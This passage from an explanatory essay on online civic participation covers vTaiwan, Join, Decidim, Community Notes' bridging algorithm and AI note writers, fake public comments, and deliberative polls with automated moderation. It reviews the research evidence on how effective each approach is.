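The promise to respond depended on individual ministers. Jaclyn Tsai made it, and Tang took it over after becoming digital minister in 2016. A clause in a planned digital communications act would have required the cabinet to answer citizen-led forums, but the act didn't pass. Tang blamed a technicality, since the clause gave the job to the cabinet while the president had promised a new digital ministry. Others saw a lack of interest. In 2018 Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth", and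 a legislator from the ruling party said it had come "close to death" at times.

According to Li Vigni, Tang coordinated vTaiwan until 2022 and then ran the new digital ministry until 2024, and nobody has since taken over connecting vTaiwan to the government. Volunteers now run it alone. People Powered reports that five to seven are active and that their events draw about 50 people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop for a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024. Polis sorted the voters into five opinion groups, the most it allows, averaging about 21 people each.

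The volunteers still have some influence. They presented the results to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and their coordinator says the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law reflect some of the feedback. But they told People Powered they have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. They look instead for signs of influence, such as an invitation to another consultation or a politician mentioning their work.

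The government has put more effort into Join, its own petition platform, which began a few months after vTaiwan. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can submit a proposal, and the agencies responsible must give a reasoned response if at least 5,000 people support it. By June 2022 people had submitted 13,853 proposals, and 289 of them, about 2%, had reached the threshold. One petition, to allow online sales of menstrual cups, gathered 6,100 signatures within two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017.

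Join also has permanent staff, civil servants in every ministry called "participation officers". Tang said in 2020 that they choose two cases a month for longer meetings modelled on vTaiwan's. By then they had handled about 60 cases, and Join had received over 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million, although some may only have read a page.

The government's duty to reply on Join gives petitioners a written reason they can dispute, even when it disagrees with them. But most people on Join only sign, so there is little of the back-and-forth that vTaiwan's organisers wanted, and petitioners may have barely discussed the question the government answers. vTaiwan's participants discuss a question at length but may get no answer.

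### Austria, Kentucky and Barcelona

In 2022 Austria combined Polis with a citizens' assembly on climate policy. About 100 residents, drawn by lot, met over six weekends. More than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into the meetings, according to Gelauff. Polis attracts people who are already interested, and random selection helps with this because the assembly's members could weigh the online results instead of leaving the decision to the people who took part online. The assembly also adds a step between an online vote and a law.

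The assembly delivered 93 recommendations that summer. The government had no obligation to adopt them, and the larger party in the coalition, the conservative People's Party, had shown little enthusiasm for the assembly. The targets in Austria's climate protection law had expired in 2020, and the coalition had not replaced them by the 2024 election. The assembly may have influenced smaller measures, but its six weekends of work and the contributions of 5,000 online participants did not settle the coalition's main disagreement.

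Bowling Green, Kentucky, had more participants for its size. In early 2025 the surrounding county, which expects its population to double by 2050, asked residents what they wanted for the area. In about a month, 7,890 people, or about 6% of the county's residents, cast over a million votes on nearly 4,000 statements. Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to sort the statements into topics and summarise the results. Reports often describe the turnout as a tenth of the city's population, but the whole county could take part.

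About 2,370 statements, more than half of the total, had at least 80% agreement. This is encouraging in a country as divided as the United States, but Polis doesn't ask people to rank statements, so the result is of very little use to officials choosing between, say, a new park and a new clinic. The results went to volunteer groups working on a plan for 2050, so much of any uptake will come years from now.

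Barcelona has the strongest routine for responding to residents. Its platform, Decidim, lets them propose projects and argue for or against them, and the city explains in writing why it accepts or rejects each proposal. When it accepts a proposal, it names the rule or plan that contains it. One of Li Vigni's interviewees said the city adopted this practice partly because Spanish law doesn't allow it to make votes on proposals binding.

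Barcelona says it has approved more than 70% of citizens' proposals. Li Vigni points out that this figure includes proposals already in the mayor's political programme. If 40 of 100 proposals were already in the programme, and the city approved those and 30 others, the approval rate would be 70%, but at most 30 of the approvals could be new policy. The platform has over 140,000 registered users, but a typical process involves only a few dozen people, most of them already politically active.

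A government can also collect comments and change almost nothing. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of government consultations about AI, reports that Colombia published its final AI roadmap in February 2024, six days after the consultation closed. The government wrote that citizens' feedback had "improved" the document, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked as coming from the public.

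### Millions of fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. One college student who opposed the repeal submitted about 7.7 million using made-up names.

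That December, the commission repealed the rule. American law requires an agency to respond to significant arguments in the comments but not to follow the majority, so the fake comments didn't formally decide the result. But they made the totals meaningless and made it easier to dismiss the real people who had written in.

Duplicate comments are fairly easy to find, but comments that are each worded differently are harder to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of all comments on the proposal. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from real comments. Weiss then told the agency which comments to remove. Language models have become far more fluent since then.

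Polis has some protection against fake accounts, because each participant votes on many statements and organisers can require people to log in. vTaiwan's organisers also told participants in the Uber survey that it was not meant as a headcount. But fake accounts that vote alike could still create an opinion group or lower the support for a consensus statement. A city that counts votes has to decide how much proof of identity to demand, and stricter checks will discourage some real people from taking part.

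The table compares these cases by what officials owe participants and what they did with the result, the two things officials most often leave vague.

| Case | Who took part | What officials owed them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, vTaiwan, 2015 | Over 4,500 voters | A minister's promise to act or explain | Later rules resemble the agreed points, but the fines and suspension weren't among them |
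| Join, to June 2022 | 13,853 proposals | A reasoned reply to those with 5,000 supporters | 289 qualified |
| Austria, 2022 | Over 5,000 online, about 100 in the assembly | Nothing binding | 93 recommendations, but no new climate law by 2024 |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 voters | Nothing binding | Results passed to planning groups |
| Decidim, Barcelona | Over 140,000 registered users | By city practice, a written explanation | Over 70% approved, including existing plans |
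| US net neutrality, 2017 | Over 22 million comments, most of them fake | By law, a response to significant arguments | The agency went ahead with its plan |

### Would officials have decided differently?

None of these cases has a comparison group. In a 2019 review cited by Li Vigni, Santini and Carvalho found that about 70% of 179 evaluations and cases of online participation had no measure of its effect on decisions. Research on related forms of participation gives some idea of what that effect might be.

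In a 2018 study, Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes run by Spanish local governments. Proposals were more likely to survive if they were cheap, didn't challenge existing policy and had supporters inside the administration, a pattern the researchers called "cherry-picking". The finding suggests that a high approval rate may partly reflect what officials already wanted, as Barcelona's does.

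It also matters whether the people who take part online want different things from everyone else. In 2014 the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul let residents vote on budget priorities online or on paper. Jonathan Mellon and colleagues found that online and paper voters differed clearly in their demographics but made much the same choices. This is reassuring about online voting on a fixed list, but less so about platforms such as vTaiwan, where the mostly young and highly educated participants also write the options.

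Tang argues that vTaiwan's critics expect it to do parliament's job. The process was meant for the earliest stage of a new issue, when ministers know almost nothing about it, and it produces a question that everyone can live with. "We don't want to contest our legitimacy with that of representative democracy," Tang told Noveck in the 2020 interview. On this view, the alcohol consultation worked because it broke a deadlock, whatever parliament did afterwards. Noveck had hoped for something similar, with a few hundred interested people helping officials instead of a whole nation debating.

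A petition on Join gives some support to the argument about agenda-setting. It proposed caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse, and more than 10,000 people voted in the discussion that followed. They disagreed about caning, but the points they agreed on were about prevention, and officials went on to consider alcohol locks for drunk drivers' cars. A yes-or-no petition would not have produced that idea. Still, a defender who relies on agenda-setting can't also cite the 80% figure, because that is a claim about government action.

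Participation may also make a decision more legitimate without changing it. The best evidence is an offline experiment from 2010, in which the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at the usual meetings of local representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to broadly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the projects and more willing to contribute to them.

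Such satisfaction is valuable if the vote was real, but a government would also want it from a consultation it planned to ignore. After the alcohol bill died, Chia-Liang Kao, one of g0v's founders, called this danger "openwashing" and said that "the end goal is legislation".

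## Rating notes across political divides: Community Notes

Agreement on Polis has no effect until an official acts on it, but on X, formerly Twitter, software acts on agreement automatically. In the Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Once enough people who usually disagree have rated a note helpful, X shows it under the post to everyone. Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, counted about 1.6 million notes by 227,702 people in its first four years.

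### Can lay people check facts?

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers research each of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They also paid 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 of the articles each after reading only the headlines and opening lines.

The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When eight lay people, balanced between the parties, were told who published the article, their average rating correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly different from 0.62. With 22 lay people, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

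That doesn't make the crowd better than a professional, because Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.72. All three chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for only 49% of the articles, so the correct answer was often in doubt. A crowd of 26 correctly classified about 83% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the others.

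The researchers balanced these crowds and assigned them articles at random, whereas contributors on X choose what to write about and what to rate. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that contributors were more likely to write negative notes on their political opponents' posts and to rate their opponents' notes unhelpful. A plain average of their ratings would therefore depend partly on which side had more raters.

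### How the model chooses a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system at Twitter, deal with this by predicting each rating from four things:

**rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater position × note position)**

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. Raters and notes each have a position on a single line, and raters tend to like notes on their own side of zero. Without data on anyone's politics, the software finds the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the first three terms than on the positions, so the model explains approval by shared viewpoint as far as it can and attributes only the rest to a note's quality.

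Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and each sits at −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ignoring the penalty, the model would score two invented notes like this:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 42 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 42 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 84% |
| Note position | 0.5 | 0 |
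| Note quality | 0.10 | 0.44 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 from the right and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 from the left, which matches the votes. In the 2022 version, a note needed a quality of at least 0.40 to appear, so only note B would have appeared. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have allowed both. Unlike Polis, the model doesn't sort people into groups, so its results don't depend on how many groups the software finds.

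"Quality" here means approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain, so a false note that appeals to both sides would score well.

A note that scored −0.08 or lower counted as not helpful, and anything in between stayed at "needs more ratings". X has changed the details repeatedly but still requires agreement between contributors "from different points of view", according to its help page. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that by June 2026 a note generally needed at least ten ratings to appear.

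New contributors have to rate other people's notes before they can write their own. They earn points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, which rewards them for guessing what others will think. This creates the risk of copying that Surowiecki warned about. The 2022 version limited that risk by judging raters only on ratings they gave before the note's status was public.

### What published notes do

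Published notes seem to be accurate on at least one subject. A 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of them entirely accurate. Claims about vaccines are probably easier to check against published research than claims about a politician's motives. Note writers also rely on other people's checking. Mohammadi and colleagues found that Wikipedia was among the three sites cited most often, and research they review found that one note in twenty refers to professional fact-checkers.

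Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Those who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts they were attached to. This figure doesn't measure the effect on a post's total spread, because each repost can lead to more.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that effect using 40,074 posts from 2023, of which 6,753 received a published note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never qualified for publication, choosing the weights so that the two had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 45.7% fewer reposts than their comparisons.

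Counting reposts from before the note as well, the reduction was only 11.4%. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. The result depended heavily on speed:

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% |
| 12–23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Over 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% |

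Posts with published notes may have been more plainly false than the comparison posts, and so more likely to fade anyway. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour. Another team, using a different method, estimated similar reductions of 46–55% for the same months.

Total views fell by only 5.7%, so notes did more to limit sharing than viewing. Notes also don't seem to make the users they correct post fewer misleading claims, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). In *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, Mehrotra (2026) reported in July that X is working on alerts for anyone who liked, replied to or reposted a post before its note appeared.

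### Why most notes never appear

In the first four years, 8.3% of notes reached helpful status and 87.7% stayed at "needs more ratings". The notes that appeared took an average of 26 hours to do so. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, more than any other post, and none reached helpful status.

Many of these notes didn't deserve to appear. Contributors often write a note just to argue that a post doesn't need one. Others don't appear because hardly anyone looks at them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes waiting for more ratings had fewer than ten.

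But most notes that get enough ratings still don't reach a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. Raters didn't agree enough on the other 80% or so.

Community Notes is particularly weak on elections. In the three days before the 2024 US presidential election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, and only about 13% were about the election, according to Poynter (2024). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 74% of accurate notes about that election never appeared. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (eNCA, 2026) describes a study done before the 2026 midterms, which found that the system had missed the vast majority of false election claims, including some that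 X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. In such studies the researchers decide which claims are false, and X's defenders can dispute their choices, but all three reports suggest the same weakness.

Because a note needs support from both sides, a determined minority can try to block it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that was rated helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that rating. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. In simulations that Mohammadi and colleagues review, even a small fraction of biased or careless raters could keep good notes from appearing.

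Partisanship also helps by motivating people to do unpaid work. In another study from the same review, contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, and their flags were not noticeably worse. Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia likewise wrote better-rated articles. Posts by Republicans receive more notes than posts by Democrats. This could be because Republicans' posts are misleading more often or because contributors scrutinize them more, and the number of notes doesn't show which.

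### Meta's version and AI-written notes

In 2025 Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its version also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree, as measured only by their ratings of other notes, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. Contributors cite professional fact-checkers, so replacing the professionals could also weaken the notes.

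The results from X may not carry over to Meta, whose users and posts differ. Researchers could measure X's system because X publishes its notes, ratings and code. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation, argues for the same openness. It says that public criticism of slow notes led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

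X has also turned to AI to speed up Community Notes. Since September 2025, it has let developers connect programs that propose notes, while people still do the rating. A year later, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day had risen by 86%.

X runs the largest of these writers. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X ran all six AI accounts that dominate the system.

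On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Some of them might have written their own if the AI had not written one first, so the 42% doesn't show how many posts would have had no note without the AI.

X trained one of its two writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and can delete it once three people have rated it. This spares volunteers a lot of wasted effort, but every step selects for approval, and a correct note that divides its first few raters may disappear before anyone else sees it. Miller and colleagues evaluated how the program's notes did on approval, speed and views, but did not check whether they were accurate.

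The arrangement therefore depends on human raters noticing mistakes. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' reluctance to make an effort already threatens the system. If raters don't open the sources, a fluent note with a wrong citation could be approved.

### Does requiring agreement protect trust?

Critics object that the rule hides accurate notes where people most need them. If every left-leaning rater in the example above finds a note helpful, 60% of right-leaning raters must also find it helpful for it to reach a quality of 0.40. If slightly more than 40% of right-leaning raters reject a true note because they dislike its conclusion, readers on both sides never see it.

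Wojcik and colleagues knowingly chose to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones, which could damage the system's reputation. Professional fact-checkers have a serious reputation problem among Republicans, 70% of whom thought them biased in one poll that Allen and colleagues cite.

Some evidence suggests that the rule helps. In a Twitter survey, Democrats rated the model's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more. In a later survey, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between the parties. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 55% on right-leaning posts and 43% on left-leaning ones, so conservative audiences don't seem to ignore them.

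But unlike ordinary warning labels, notes also explain what is wrong with a post. An experiment that *The Laziness of the Crowd* reviews found that people trusted notes more than simple misinformation flags mainly because of the explanation, not because they trusted community fact-checkers more in general. A professional could write the same explanation without waiting for political opponents to approve it. The agreement rule may still prevent notes that one side would resent, but it probably deserves less credit for trust than its defenders give it.

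The rule is easier to defend as a way to decide what a platform shows under someone's post than as the platform's only protection against false claims. A missing note may also mislead readers. Earlier research on warning labels found that people can take the absence of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the claim. Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether this happens on X. If it does, a false election claim whose notes are stuck at "needs more ratings" could look more credible than it would on a platform without notes.

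## Organised discussion online

Contributors to Community Notes can approve each other's work without talking to each other. The organisers of a deliberative poll instead put people who disagree into the same conversation and survey them before and after it. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced these polls in the 1990s to estimate what a population would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly.

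### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers recruit a random sample of the population, typically 200 to 300 people for an in-person event, and survey their opinions before giving them any information. Participants then get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator who expresses no opinions, and each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants answer the same survey again individually and are not asked to reach a consensus.

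Opinions can also change because of the news, or because people think harder about a question the second time they see it. Organisers therefore usually give the same surveys to a control group that doesn't deliberate. If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 41% to 44% in the control group, the estimated effect is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. This is the effect of the whole event, so it doesn't show whether the briefing, the experts or the conversation changed people's minds.

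### Stanford's automated moderator

Travel, hotels and trained moderators make in-person polls expensive, and Fishkin's centre ran only a little over 50 of them between 1990 and 2017. Stanford has since built a video platform on which small groups meet without a human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who helped to develop the platform, describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025, and 54 events had at least 100 participants each.

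A group ideally has 8 to 15 members, and normally only one of them can speak at a time. These are the usual settings, most of which organisers can change:

| Situation | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Someone asks to speak | Gives them 45 seconds, or a place in a queue that everyone can see |
| Someone has an urgent point | Lets them interrupt for 15 seconds |
| Nobody has spoken for 20 seconds | Prompts the whole group |
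| One person has been silent for three minutes | Prompts that person privately |
| Someone wants to move to the next topic | Polls the group, and moves on if more than half of those who respond agree |
| A topic has taken 120% of its time | Moves on anyway |
| The live transcript contains possible abuse | Polls the other members, then alerts a human supervisor |

Some of the private prompts mention whichever argument from the briefing the group has discussed least. In the last 15 minutes, members propose questions for the experts, edit them and vote for two.

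The queue stops anyone from dominating, but it slows the conversation down. With four people waiting, someone who wants to answer a point may not get to speak for three minutes. In a one-hour session, instructions take about 5 minutes and the questions for the experts take 15, so 12 people share the remaining 40 minutes, or a little over three minutes each.

The program doesn't correct false statements, because Fishkin's rules forbid human moderators from doing so. The rule protects the moderator's neutrality, but a mistake stated confidently will go uncorrected unless another participant challenges it or the group happens to ask the experts about it.

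### Does meeting online change the result?

Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Shanto Iyengar compared online and face-to-face polls on US foreign policy in 2004. Opinions moved in broadly the same directions online, but by less. A recent trial in Finland provides stronger evidence because it assigned people to a format at random. Some met in person or on an ordinary video call, in both cases with a human moderator, and others used Stanford's platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This result mostly held in a similar trial in Nepal, where the platform carried only sound.

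These results support the case for cheaper polls. They are weaker evidence that the automated conversations are as good as the moderated ones, because the briefing alone could have caused much of the shift in every format. Gelauff and colleagues also say they have not managed to reproduce the friendships people form over coffee and shared meals.

### Climate policy in 104 small groups

In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy on the platform, in an online edition of America in One Room. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Bolotnyy, Fishkin and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the organisers, compares them with 661 people from the same survey panel who only filled in the questionnaires. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35%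 to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of building new nuclear plants. Most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

The organisers focused on 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party started at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. On 22 of these, opinions changed significantly compared with the control group, and overall the parties moved closer together.

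The organisers call this depolarisation, but they define the term broadly. It includes cases where only one party moves, and Republicans did most of the moving here. It also includes cases where both parties end up on the same side of the scale without getting any closer. For example, it would count as depolarisation if Republicans moved from 6 to 4 and Democrats from 3 to 1, even though the gap would still be 3 points.

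An earlier in-person event gave similar results. In 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved closer on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals. Participants moved to the left on four of the issues and to the right on the economy, which is some evidence that the format doesn't simply push people towards one party.

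### Talking compared with thinking alone

Reading a good briefing might change people's minds without any discussion. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), tested this in 2017 on the topic of immigration reform, with constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The senators did not join the discussions, but participants knew the senators would receive a report.

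The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions and analysed 402 who completed the final survey. In the first, 198 people discussed the issue by text chat in 39 moderated groups of two to nine. In the second, 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush. In the third, 102 people had the same information but could skip it. The table shows how many percentage points the first two conditions raised each outcome above the third.

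| Outcome | Thinking alone | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the session | 4 | 10 |
| Feeling of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers in a six-question quiz | 7 | 4 |
| All nine outcomes combined | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Discussion did significantly better on the first three outcomes and on the combined score. People who had thought alone did slightly better on the quiz, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither condition reduced anger about immigration. People who discussed the issue therefore felt more strongly that they had learned something, but they didn't know more than people who had studied it alone.

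The discussions also lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the questionnaires took 10 to 20 minutes. Some of the extra enthusiasm may come from spending longer on the subject, or from having company.

Critics of deliberation often worry that confident and educated people benefit most. Minozzi and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefits differed by education, race, gender or dislike of conflict. But 81% of their sample had a college degree, and they acknowledge that the study was so small that it could detect only very large differences. They conclude that discussion "may well be worth" its cost, but also write that its costs could plausibly outweigh its benefits. The second statement is more consistent with the small effects.

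### When groups move to extremes

Sunstein predicted that like-minded people who talk to each other will become more extreme, as his groups in Colorado did. Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 published studies of group discussion and polarisation, going back to 1966. In 29 of them discussion increased polarisation, and in 31 it reduced it. The rest found no effect or had mixed results. This even split hides large differences between types of discussion:

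| Type of discussion | Studies | Polarisation rose | Polarisation fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

The first two rows support Sunstein, although seven of eleven studies is little evidence for a law of group behaviour. The two online figures differ because of a single study, so the table gives little reason to think that meeting online pushes people's views apart.

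Facilitation appears to have the largest effect. A facilitator can make sure that both sides are heard and that people stay polite. But Caluwaerts and colleagues point out that participants may also guess what the facilitator hopes to see. Design features also tend to occur together. Political scientists often provide both facilitators and briefings, and 59% of their studies found that polarisation fell. Social psychologists more often study brief discussions of set problems, and 58% of their studies found that it rose. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish the result their colleagues expect. A table that compares one feature at a time can't separate these explanations or show whether a good facilitator would keep a like-minded group from becoming more extreme.

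The studies also use "polarisation" to mean two different things. Some measure whether a whole group moves towards one extreme, as Sunstein predicted, while others measure whether people split into two camps. The same event can reduce one kind of polarisation and increase the other. In the climate poll, the two parties moved closer together, but participants who had slightly favoured climate action at the start came to favour it more strongly.

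### Who changed places with whom

A group's members can change their minds a great deal without the group becoming more or less divided. Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. If each moves halfway towards the average of 5, their new ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. If their new ratings are instead 6, 3, 7 and 4, the spread is the same as in the first case, but the person who was originally the strongest supporter now rates the proposal lower than the person who was originally the strongest opponent.

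Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They measure it by taking every pair of participants and checking whether the one who gave the higher rating before the event still gives the higher rating afterwards:

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs**

In the first case, all six pairs keep their order, so Kendall's rank correlation (τ) is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.

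The researchers applied this measure to two international polls that Meta ran with Stanford. They report that participants were randomly assigned to deliberation or a control group.

| | 2022 poll, 32 countries | 2023 poll, 4 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ, participants | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ, control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
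| Questions with more mixing among participants | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
| Questions on which participants' opinions spread out | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |
| Questions on which the control group's opinions spread out | 2 of 71 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, but its effect on disagreement varied by issue. In the 2022 poll, participants' opinions spread out on 39% of the questions and converged on the rest. A different list of questions could therefore have led to a headline about either consensus or division.

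The extra mixing was small. In the 2022 poll, about 38% of pairs changed order (τ = 0.248), compared with about 35% in the control group. Both figures include some ties that the researchers broke at random. Most of the reshuffling would have happened without deliberation, probably because people answer unfamiliar questions somewhat differently each time. Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing may be a sign that people engaged with the arguments, but it could also be a sign of confusion, because people who answered at random would mix even more.

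The researchers looked for the influence of arguments in transcripts from a 2021 event with 38 US colleges and universities. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, and added new ideas. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and so did their members who had said nothing on that topic. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

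The event had no control group, and the briefing could have shaped both what people said and what they later believed. The result is still a reason to be cautious about calling such opinion changes reasoned, because a vivid but unrepresentative story counts as a well-justified argument on this scale. The result also suggests that a participant's final opinion depends partly on which group they join, so a poll needs many groups before their average is informative about the public.

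### Mapping arguments instead of posting replies

Written forums have no speaking queue, and people compete for attention by posting. *The medium is the message* (Klein and Majdoubi, 2024) argues that this competition rewards extreme language, especially in large discussions, because a furious post gets noticed where a moderate one doesn't. It proposes using an argument map instead, in which participants build a shared, organised collection of possible answers to a question, with the arguments for and against each. In a map about a new bus lane, for example, "it will delay ambulances" would appear once, under the proposal it opposes, and anyone who disagreed would attach a reply to it.

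In one evaluation, a structured discussion had 50% fewer highly toxic posts than an unstructured one. Toxic comments were defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones likely to make people leave. If fewer people leave, the discussion keeps a wider range of views, which improves the process. But the group may not reach better conclusions, because a polite discussion can still be full of false claims.

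### Are the new opinions better?

An opinion about how much to spend on cutting emissions cannot be checked against a correct answer, so researchers look for indirect signs of improvement. They check whether people know more facts, whether their opinions fit their reasons, and whether the changes last.

Participants in the climate poll became more likely to agree with four statements about climate change that *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes as factual. One, that human emissions are warming the planet, has overwhelming scientific support. Another, that failing to address rising temperatures "will threaten human life on earth within the next century", is a vague forecast, so stronger agreement with it may show greater concern rather than greater knowledge.

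The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009, provides a larger test of knowledge. A panel of about 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days questioning advocates and experts about a ballot measure, then writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews in five states, with 10,872 respondents. The experiments randomly assigned voters to see the panel's statement, the official guide or nothing. Respondents then judged whether claims about the measure were true and said how confident they were.

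Voters who read the statement gave more accurate answers. Among white respondents, the share of answers that were both confident and correct was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers. The difference was about 7 points among Hispanic respondents, and the gains for Black and Asian respondents were also slightly smaller than for white ones. Neither trust in deliberation nor prior knowledge explained these gaps. Gains did not vary with education, gender or age.

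These voters didn't deliberate, so the experiments show that a small panel can usefully inform people who never take part. That may matter more than what the panel members learn, because a state has millions of voters. But the researchers drew their questions from the statements and showed respondents the text before they answered, whereas a voter at home may never open the pamphlet.

The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people's opinions fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the possible policies. The index then compares every pair of participants, and it is high when pairs agree about the policies to the same degree as they agree about the considerations. For example, two residents would lower the score if they both cared most about keeping a town quiet but ranked three road schemes in opposite orders. A group can score well without reaching a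 consensus, because pairs who disagree about both the considerations and the policies do not lower the score.

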